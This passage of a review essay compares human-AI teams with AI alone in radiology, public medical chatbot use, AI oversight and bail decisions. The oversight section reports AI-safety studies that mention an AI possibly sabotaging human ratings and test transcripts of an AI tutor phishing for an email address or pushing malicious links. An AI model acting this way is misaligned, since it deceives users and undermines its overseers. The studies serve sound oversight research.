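Even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Every reading came with a suggestion, so the table doesn't show how much worse radiologists did than they would have without AI. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have led radiologists to trust the later ones more than they deserved.

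Experience clearly mattered here, whereas it didn't predict who benefited from CheXpert. One possible reason is that experienced radiologists rely less on all advice, good and bad. They would then lose less from an AI's mistakes and gain less from its correct answers, and these effects could cancel out in an average. The form of the advice may also matter, since a definite rating is easier to copy than a list of probabilities.

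### Recent studies that also score the AI alone

Several reader studies from 2025 and 2026 report all three conditions, and their results differ a good deal.

| Task | Measure | Human alone | Team | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer on MRI | AUC | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.947 |
| Intussusception on children's X-rays | Sensitivity | 49.7% | 47.6% | 81.7% |
| | Specificity | 77.1% | 93% | 81.7% |
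| Difficult strokes on MRI | Sensitivity | 74.6% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| | Specificity | 88.8% | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Mammogram ratings, mid-level readers | Macro-F1 | 46.1% | 56.4% | 52.9% |
| Mammogram ratings, senior readers | Macro-F1 | 51.1% | 55.0% | 52.9% |

In the most typical study, *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, the 61 readers improved with AI but closed only about half of the gap between them and the AI alone. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, trainees reached an AUC of at most 0.89 with help from an AI that scored 0.93 by itself.

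Intussusception is an emergency in which one part of a child's bowel slides into another. In *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, three radiologists used the AI to dismiss false alarms but not to find more cases. Among 100 children with the condition and 100 without it, the radiologists using the AI would miss about 34 more cases than the AI alone and raise about 11 fewer false alarms, a trade few hospitals would want.

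In *Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging*, by contrast, human readers were clearly useful at the cut-off the AI was using. The AI alone found nearly every stroke but also flagged half of the scans without one. Readers using it missed only slightly more strokes and removed about two thirds of the false alarms. A stricter cut-off might have removed many of the same false alarms without a human, though it would also have missed more strokes. The readers' specificity figures are also based on only 80 readings.

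Radiologists working with AI outperformed the AI alone in *A Versatile Foundation Model for AI-enabled Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), which tested a system called VersaMammo. The study used macro-F1, which measures how well readers find the images in each rating category without including others by mistake, then averages the scores across categories. The AI scored only 1.8 points higher than senior radiologists, so the two were well matched. But the study had just six radiologists, and mid-level readers with AI did better than senior readers with AI, which suggests that chance played some part.

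In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, which had four readers, pooling the opinions of the radiologist and the AI also outperformed the AI alone. Pooling is closer to combining two judgments with a formula than to having a doctor read the AI's advice and decide.

The size of the AI's lead explains some of these differences, as it did in the 2024 meta-analysis. Fracture detection may therefore be a promising area for teams. According to *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, a 2026 review, AI alone is not consistently better than experienced radiologists, particularly when a fracture is subtle or in an awkward place.

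### Role separation

In July 2025, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argued in the journal *Radiology* that radiologists and AI should mostly stop judging the same images together. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three alternatives:

- The AI goes first, for example by gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
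- The radiologist goes first, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Each case goes to the AI, to a radiologist or to both, depending on how complex and clear it is.

Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he considers the third, case allocation, the most promising. It also has the best evidence, though much of it comes from the chest X-ray experiment, which Rajpurkar helped to run. That experiment gives less support to the proposal's option of sending some cases to a radiologist working with AI, since this was rarely the best choice.

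*A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) provides some independent support. It modeled mammography systems in which the AI decides the clearest cases and a radiologist reads the rest. When the AI and the radiologist were close in skill, this division could beat both. In one dataset, the AI was much better than the single radiologist studied, and every version of the division beat the radiologist, but none beat the AI alone. Dividing the cases therefore avoids the errors people make when they combine evidence, but a much weaker reader still can't help on cases that the AI also reads better.

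There is less evidence for the first two alternatives. In the chest X-ray experiment, patient histories improved accuracy, so an AI that collected them reliably could help. But the researchers supplied the histories and didn't test whether an AI would leave out something important. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programs in real clinics to settle such questions. Breast-screening programs have already tried some ways of dividing the work, and a few systems report scans as normal without a radiologist's review.

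### What the laboratory leaves out

Reader studies usually include far more disease than radiologists see at work, because a study with few sick patients couldn't estimate sensitivity precisely. In the stroke study, 68% of readings were of scans with a stroke, and 80% of the AI's alarms were correct. If 5% of scans showed a stroke and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 9% of the AI's alarms would be correct, compared with 23% of those raised by readers who used it. Readers who expect disease in most images may also flag more of them, so sensitivity and specificity may differ in ordinary work.

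Radiologists might be less careful in an experiment because their mistakes don't hurt anyone. Agarwal and colleagues have some evidence against this. Their participants were about as accurate as the Stanford radiologists who first read the same X-rays for real patients, and a cash bonus for accuracy did not significantly change the results. But a bonus is a poor substitute for the fear of missing a cancer or being sued, which might affect how willing a radiologist is to overrule an AI.

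Radiologists in these experiments also lack some of the information they normally use. None of the patients in the chest X-ray study had earlier X-rays for comparison, and the radiologists couldn't call the treating doctor. If radiologists notice things in old scans that the AI doesn't receive, these studies will underestimate what radiologists can add.

Finally, participants usually have little time to get used to the AI. Agarwal and colleagues showed theirs 50 example cases beforehand, more practice than most studies offer but far less than a radiologist gets from daily use. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually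 right, but they may also have had less time to question its findings, since the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. The patients' death rate didn't change, but that is too imprecise a measure to show whether the radiologists had become better at spotting the AI's mistakes or had just stopped looking for them.

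## Trials of the public using chatbots for medical advice

People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms may get a poor answer even from a model that could give a good one, because most of them, unlike physicians, don't know which facts about a patient matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK.

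### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, ranging from a common cold and hay fever to a blood clot in the lungs and bleeding around the brain. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, including irrelevant details. Participants imagined they were the patient and chose where to seek care from five options, from self-care to an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice.

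The three doctors had agreed on the right place to seek care. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario, and a participant's answer counted as correct if it named at least one of those conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before it answers). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions.

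| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naming a relevant condition** | | | |
| Model given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| **Choosing the right place to seek care** | | | |
| Model given the full case | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

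People using a model did worse than the same model alone on both questions, although for Llama 3 the difference in choosing care was too small to distinguish from chance. They also did no better than the control group on either question, so these human-AI teams did not achieve augmentation. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using a model, which implies that the control group named one in at most about 48% of cases. All four groups were about equally good at choosing where to seek care, and were right 43% of the time overall.

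The gap in naming conditions is probably smaller than it looks. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so a longer list had a better chance of being marked correct. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model asked for every relevant condition can easily list more. On the question about care, which had a single right answer, the models averaged 56%, about 13 points better than people.

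### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full case, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. Even when a relevant condition had come up, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time or more. Performance therefore fell both before and after the model gave its suggestions.

Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. In one published conversation, a participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would normally ask about. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress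 could be the cause, and one deliberately held back information to check the model's suggestions against it.

People may be aware of this risk. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) studied 15 people using chatbots for health information, and six worried about leaving out something important.

The models made mistakes too. Two participants given the scenario about bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It advised the other to lie down in a dark room. News Decoder's *Does AI know more than your doctor?* concludes that one word caused the difference. It may have, but language models can also give different answers to the same message, and one pair of conversations can't show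 which explanation is right. Either way, the symptoms both people reported are enough to suggest an emergency, so GPT-4o should have asked how the headache began or sent both of them to a hospital.

In two other conversations, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

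Participants then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Under the trial's scoring rule, they could have reached about 69% by listing every condition the model mentioned. Such a list would be less useful in a real illness, where a patient has to know which possibility to act on.

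### Why benchmarks and simulated patients missed the problem

Developers often test medical models with exam questions. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection based on medical licensing exams. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model scored higher on the exam questions than its users did at naming conditions. The exam scores were also poor predictors of the users' scores. In several combinations, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

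An exam question supplies the relevant facts and a short list of possible answers, so it leaves out both steps at which information was lost in the trial: describing the case and deciding which suggestion to believe.

Simulated patients seem like a better test, because they have to hold a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge and consult each of the three models, for a total of 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, which is about as often as the models chose it when given the full case. The simulation also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard, since its scores were only weakly related to people's scores for choosing care and unrelated to them for naming conditions.

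One likely reason is that a language model playing an ignorant patient still tends to mention the facts that matter. Another is that copies of one model behave much more alike than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the ten simulated patients were either all correct or all wrong about where to seek care.

### What "AI alone" includes

The AI-alone score of 95% in this trial depends on a complete, well-written case that doctors had drafted and revised until they agreed on it. Patients do not normally have such a document. Unlike an AI that reads X-rays, which can work from the image alone, a chatbot can learn about a headache only from the person who has it. Removing the people from the conversations would therefore not have raised the models' score to 95%, because those people were the only source of the facts.

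A fairer test of AI alone would have the model interview the person and would then score the model's own conclusion. The 69% in conversation is a rough estimate of that score, but it is probably low because nobody had instructed these models to interview the person. The same caution applies to the physician trials with written cases.

### The objection that participants were not patients

Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and bioethicist, and Abe Baker-Butler made the main objection to the trial in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (September 2026), a post on the physician Robert Wachter's newsletter. They argue that the trial tested laypeople describing an illness they had only read about, rather than patients talking to AI about their own. They write that a person who really had the worst headache of their life would say so, whereas a participant reduced it to a "bad headache". They also argue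 that an AI can collect the facts by asking questions, and cite studies in which it did, including one where physicians rated AMIE's history-taking above that of doctors.

The first part of the objection is a fair point about the trial's limits. Participants earned £2.25 and had nothing at stake, and they could not answer a follow-up question about anything the scenario left out. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the trial did not capture the urgency and stress of real symptoms. The University of Oxford's press release (2026) was less careful. It warned of risks to people seeking help with "their own medical symptoms", although no participant in the trial was seeking help with their own symptoms.

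But the headache example does not match the conversations printed in the paper. Both participants described a terrible headache, and the missing fact was that it had started suddenly. A real patient would know how the headache started but might not know to mention it. Wachter had similarly said that patients usually can't tell which parts of their case are important.

The control group also weakens the objection, because its members read the same scenarios for the same pay and named relevant conditions more often. Working from someone else's symptoms can't by itself explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine. Participants also had an advantage over real patients because they could consult a clear written summary while they typed.

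The objection also doesn't address the correct suggestions that people ignored. Emanuel and Baker-Butler want AI that can order tests and prescribe treatment by itself, in which case the patient would not have to pick out the right diagnosis. But someone using a chatbot at home still has to decide whether to go to the hospital.

### Letting the system ask the questions

The three models in the Oxford trial are now old, but better medical knowledge alone could not have closed much of the gap in naming conditions, because the models already scored about 95% when given the full case. Newer models would have to narrow the gap mainly by asking better questions and giving clearer advice.

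*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested the effect of a chatbot's questions. In the Fitbit app, 13,917 people discussed their own symptoms with a Google chatbot, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One version worked like an ordinary chatbot and let the user lead. The other four asked for more information, either by following a standard medical interview or by choosing their own questions. A list of five possible diagnoses counted as correct if it included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician.

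The versions that followed a standard interview were right 77.5% of the time, and those that chose their own questions were right 72.1% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, these four versions were 27.57% more accurate than the version that let the user lead. The user-led version was therefore right in about 59% of cases if that figure is a relative gain, or about 47% if it is in percentage points.

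This result partly supports the objection, since an AI that leads the interview does avoid some of the loss. But the AI still did worse when it left people to decide what to say, even though they were describing their own symptoms, so the loss in the Oxford trial was probably not just due to the scripts.

The accuracy figures may be too high for ordinary use. Only 1,228 participants had a usable diagnosis for comparison. The researchers had also discarded conversations that contained too little information to assess, which is the same failure that the Oxford trial found. Some participants had seen a clinician before they used the chatbot, so they may have known which symptoms to mention. The study also scored the AI's list rather than what participants concluded from it.

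Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarizes a study by Cotte and colleagues of patients who used an AI platform to assess their symptoms. The patients became less uncertain and used health care more appropriately, which suggests that good advice can influence what patients do, at least when they decide where to seek care.

Ordinary chatbots do not reliably interview the patient before giving advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 with four cases that began with a vague message. In 9 of the 12 model-case pairs, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Adding a short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to zero.

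Chatbots instructed to ask questions before giving advice could still miss an important fact. One patient wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning, but had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, a combination that can be fatal. Hua and colleagues ran this case with a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only when asked. Before the script made the patient mention the skipped insulin, the diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Once the patient mentioned the insulin, all the models recognized the danger. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the Oxford trial is a good reason to distrust simulated patients. The study also did not compare the models with doctors, who might have missed the diabetes too.

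Google has also tested a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a doctor. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to it up to five days before their appointments, and its suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors monitored every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they never had to stop one for safety reasons, but stepped in to correct or expand up to six. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients would have done better or worse by describing their symptoms to an ordinary chatbot, or by just waiting for the doctor.

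## Experiments on people correcting AI answers outside medicine

Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on people to notice when a model is wrong or behaving badly, which AI safety researchers call oversight. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a model can learn to repeat mistakes that the raters miss. Some of these researchers have measured how well people oversee models, with and without AI help, on tasks where a model is already the better judge.

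### Google DeepMind's case for combining people and AI

An AI could also do the rating. *Human-AI Complementarity*, first released by Google DeepMind researchers in October 2025, gives several reasons to keep people involved. An AI rater may have weaknesses that a model in training could learn to exploit, and a mix of people and AI should be harder to fool. People are also the authority on what people want, especially in new situations. And a very capable AI might deliberately sabotage the ratings, whereas institutions have long experience of guarding against dishonest people.

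Only the first reason depends much on teams being more accurate than AI. Even a person who is less accurate than the AI can be a useful check on a dishonest one, provided that the person's judgment stays independent. The researchers also expect that, by default, AI alone will consistently beat human-AI teams, which would leave little reason to keep people involved in most decisions.

In the experiment, raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its most common verdict counted as its answer, and the share of runs that gave that verdict counted as its confidence. In the paper's 2026 revision, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several paid members of the public was right 80.6% of the time.

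The researchers then let people judge only the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and people on 71.3%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%, higher than the AI or people achieved alone.

The researchers also tested nine kinds of AI help on low-confidence sentences. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. Showing only the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its conclusion, worked better. This raised people's accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. With this help, the combined system reached 91.3%.

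These figures are probably a little too high. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on. The 91.3% also came from a round open to people who had taken part before, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a later round, the raters had become more accurate without help, and seeing the AI's evidence no longer made a clear difference. Seeing the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Letting people decide the low-confidence sentences still gave an accuracy of 90.3%, higher than the AI alone.

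### The same idea on a wider range of tasks

Rishub Jain, first author of the DeepMind paper, also led two studies in 2026 that tried this approach on other tasks. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, came out in May and used 1,886 questions from nine sources, including graduate-level science, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

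GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer was used. About 420 paid members of the public also answered without the researchers' help, and each question went to three to five of them. They could search the web and use other AI tools, as long as they did not rely entirely on AI. The "human alone" scores may therefore reflect some AI help, which could also have made people's errors more like the model's.

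The researchers left out questions from one source, on which the AI was 98.3% accurate. They used 40% of the other questions to tune rules for choosing between the human and AI answers, and the remaining 952 to test them. On the test questions, people were right 49.9% of the time, the AI 68.9%, and the best rule 69.3%. That rule got four more questions right than the AI alone, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

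The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have reached only about 78% accuracy. The reverse happened on roughly 28% of questions. Picking the human answer in a random disagreement would therefore lose about three right answers for every wrong one it fixed.

The rules mostly relied on the AI's stated confidence to find the useful disagreements. That had worked at DeepMind because people did better than the AI on sentences where its confidence was low. Here, on the 122 test questions where the AI's confidence was lowest, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and people 35.2%, so low confidence mostly identified questions that were hard for both people and the AI.

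On the deception transcripts, the AI's confidence predicted its errors no better than guessing (AUC about 0.5). Yet people seemed to have the most to offer on some of these transcripts. In one set, people noticed an AI tutor steering the conversation to get a researcher's email address, which the model missed, while the model caught suspicious links that people missed. In another set, people's answers differed from the model's on 60% of the transcripts. A better way than confidence to choose between their answers could have helped a lot.

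### Showing people the AI's two best answers

The researchers also tested whether seeing the AI's reasoning would improve people's judgment on the low-confidence questions. They showed 46 new participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

The average participant's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. But the clear gain came on questions the AI answered correctly. When the AI was wrong, participants followed its suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22% of those cases, compared with 29% when they rejected the suggestions. They also tended to favor the first suggestion, even when the second was correct. The suggestions helped most when they were easy to check, for instance by directing people to the relevant part of a long story.

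In another test, the AI split each question into smaller ones and asked people to answer only those it was unsure about. This helped with questions that required looking up several separate facts, but failed on all 17 deception transcripts. In one of them, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The AI split this case into ten questions, all about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

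### How accuracy can rise while error correction falls

In a second, larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 3,957 items from eight datasets. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents and recognizing when a model was lying. The 416 paid raters gave 35,613 judgments, three for each item in each of three conditions.

The combined answer of three unaided raters was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have been right 78.0% of the time. People's errors were also less correlated with the models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with Gemini's (0.60).

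This opportunity exists partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected tasks such as finding backdoors hidden in code, where it scored about 96%. This selection makes sense for studying how to combine judgments, but the 12.7% does not estimate how much people could add to oversight in general.

Shi and colleagues tested improved versions of both kinds of help. In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without its confidence in each. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts, suggested answers to the parts where its confidence was high, and left the rest to the rater.

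| Change in raters' accuracy | Candidate answers from Sonnet | Subtasks from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% to 61.7% | 62.5% to 64.5% |
| Items the model got right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Items the model got wrong | 36.7% to 20.6% | 36.2% to 21.8% |

Gemini alone was right on about 63.4% of items. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 points on those items, which added 7.3 points to their overall accuracy (0.634 × 11.5). Their accuracy fell by 14.4 points on the other 36.6%, which subtracted 5.3 points (0.366 × 14.4). Overall, their accuracy rose by 2 points, even though they corrected far fewer of Gemini's mistakes.

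With Gemini's help, raters scored about a point higher overall than Gemini alone, which is the relevant comparison if their answer is final. But they became less useful for catching Gemini's errors, as the share of all items on which they were right and Gemini was wrong fell from 13.2% to about 8%. On detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, raters were right 89.7% of the time without help, 84.9% with subtasks and 81.2% with candidate answers. They became more accurate on the safe plans.

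When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time in a lie-detection dataset and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a person had preferred. Choosing at random would have found the right answer at least a third of the time. Raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not following its ranking. Perhaps Sonnet explained its preferred answer more persuasively, or what misled Sonnet also tended to mislead people.

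The size of these effects is uncertain because raters may not have been assigned to conditions at random. The AI helpers also could not search the web, although the models could when they worked alone on two factual datasets. This may explain part of the 26-point fall in accuracy on one of those datasets when raters saw candidate answers. On a dataset about bias and fairness, both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points.

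Rules for choosing between human and AI answers did no better than in the earlier study. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, model and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than always using the better source. Rules based on an item's content caught more of the model's errors than rules based on how consistently it answered, but they also replaced more of its right answers with wrong ones.

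For future work, they suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, as the DeepMind researchers did, or asking people for their own judgment first. Asking first would keep that judgment independent, but in several of the clinical studies described earlier, people who had committed to a wrong answer often kept it after seeing the right one.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

Creative and professional work often has no single right answer, so researchers usually ask experts or readers to score it. On such tasks, the 2024 meta-analysis found that human-AI teams outscored the better of the human or the AI working alone, but the gain was too small to distinguish from zero.

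*The Cybernetic Teammate* is a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, run from May to July 2024. They developed product ideas for their own business units, working alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist, with or without a tool based on GPT-4. Experts who did not know the conditions scored the proposals.

| Condition | Quality compared with one person without AI |
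|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it, which is good evidence that AI augments people's work. But the experiment didn't test AI developing a product idea alone, so it can't show whether the professionals improved on the AI's work or made it worse.

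Many participants took more than 75% of the sentences in their proposals almost word for word from the AI. Their contribution may have been to describe the business problem well and choose what to keep. Perhaps GPT-4 would have written an equally good proposal from a standard prompt. The researchers could easily have tested this by having GPT-4 answer the same business problems and giving its proposals to the same experts.

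The lack of an AI-only condition also affects the paper's conclusion that human judgment retains value in choosing between ideas. Participants came up with five ideas and developed one. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for participants with AI. This suggests that working with AI made people worse at choosing, but the AI never chose alone, so we don't know whether it would have done better or worse than they did.

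About 15% of pairs with AI produced a proposal in the top tenth, compared with about 8% of individuals with AI. This is the best hint that people added something, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.061). It also measures only what a second person added, not what the first person added to the AI's work.

### Writing, forecasting and programming

An experiment on story writing did include an AI-alone condition. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided the work into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, with reviewing and revising done twice. Each stage used the result of the one before. People did every stage for some stories, and AI did every stage for others. For the rest, people did one type of stage and AI did the others. Independent readers rated the stories for creativity, and the researchers measured diversity by how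 much stories from the same prompt differed in meaning.

The all-AI stories were more creative than the all-human ones but more alike. When people planned the stories, the results were about as creative as the all-AI ones and more diverse. When people revised the stories, diversity also rose, but creativity fell. Diversity changed less when people wrote or reviewed the stories.

The team's stories were therefore more diverse than the AI's, but not more creative. Diversity helps a publisher choosing from many stories, though a reader of one story would not notice it. The result also suggests that most companies may be putting human input in the wrong place by giving a person the last word. But each condition had only 21 to 24 complete chains, so the study could have missed a modest effect of human planning on creativity, in either direction.

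*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a forecasting tournament in which people and language models assessed business ventures before the outcomes were known. Combining the rankings of the best human and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the actual results, lower than the model achieved alone. The researchers combined the rankings afterward, so the person and the model could not exchange information.

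The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a more encouraging study in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the AI was instructed to be overconfident. The result leaves open whether people with AI assistance were more accurate than the AI alone.

Teams seem more likely to succeed at programming when the task is unclear. *CentaurEval* (2025), a test of what people add to AI coding, compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In one example, the AI alone failed because of distracting old code and incomplete requirements. When a person worked with it, the person changed the approach, the AI improved it and wrote most of the code, and the person checked the result. More generally, people were often better than the AI at working out what a task required, but ran out of time when they also had to do all the programming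 within 60 minutes. Teams failed when the person contributed no independent judgment.

People with AI tools also did well in *SlackBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on collaborative software projects. Three researchers who could use tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, averaged 84.5% (95% confidence interval 77% to 92%). Most of the leading agents scored well below that on their own. The study didn't test people without AI, so it can't show how much the tools helped, and three people are too few to represent programmers in general.

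*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) proposes a fuller experiment using real problems from open-source software. Some participants would work alone, some with an AI in real time, and others with it asynchronously. The AI would also attempt the problems by itself.

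## Records of judges and managers overruling algorithms

Courts and companies that use algorithms often record what the algorithm recommended, what a person decided and what happened next. Researchers can use these records to study whether people who overruled the algorithm did better than they would have by following it. The records cover thousands of real decisions by people doing their ordinary jobs, which few experiments can match. But they were kept for other purposes, and some of the outcomes researchers need are missing.

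### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing an arrested man until his trial, but the judge detains him. The judge made a mistake if the man would have come to court and committed no crime, but nobody can check this, since he was in jail. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions select which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

Researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so one option is to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. This may be unfair to the judge, who may have detained a defendant for a reason that isn't in the data.

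Many courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, which allows a better comparison. The judges see similar defendants on average, but some release more of them than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. Researchers know what happened to all 90 people the lenient judge released, so they don't have to guess how a detained person would have behaved. They can have the algorithm pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 to detain, then count how many of the other 80 got into trouble. If fewer did than among the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose the extra detentions better than the strict judge did.

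*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this kind of comparison on bail decisions in New York City. It drew on records of more than 750,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 and trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. In one simulation, letting the algorithm choose whom to detain reduced failures to appear, which the paper calls "crime", by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. The simulation had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so its results are less certain than the direct comparison between lenient and strict judges.

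Ashesh Rambachan later studied the city's judges too and estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

The judges in the study by Kleinberg and colleagues never saw the new algorithm's predictions, so the study, like Meehl's comparisons, doesn't test overrides.

### Judges who overrule a risk score

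*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided after seeing an algorithm's advice, in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions. It recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overruled 54% of those recommendations and 12% of its recommendations to release.

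A judge may overrule the algorithm simply because she wants to release more people, which isn't evidence of how accurate she is. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended.

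The study used differences in judges' leniency to estimate how often detained defendants would have misbehaved if released. Suppose 12% of released defendants misbehave under judges who release 80%, and 13% do under judges who release 90%. Extending the trend gives an estimate of 14% if judges released everyone. Repeating this for defendants below each risk score gives an estimate of the misconduct rate the algorithm would produce at each release rate.

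When the researchers ignored the random assignment and made only best-case and worst-case assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

| Who decides | Share released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Judges, on average | 83% | 15.9% |
| Algorithm's recommendations | Just over 80% | 13.8% (estimated) |
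| Nobody (everyone goes free) | 100% | 14.7% (estimated) |

At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 41% to 97%.

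Following the algorithm's recommendations would have reduced misconduct by only about one point compared with random choice, so more than half of the gap between the judges and the algorithm came from judges doing worse than chance. A more sophisticated algorithm did slightly better and outperformed about 95% of judges.

Releasing everyone would reduce the misconduct rate among released defendants, but the number who misbehaved would rise from about 13 to about 15 per 100 defendants because more people would be free.

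### The judges who beat the algorithm

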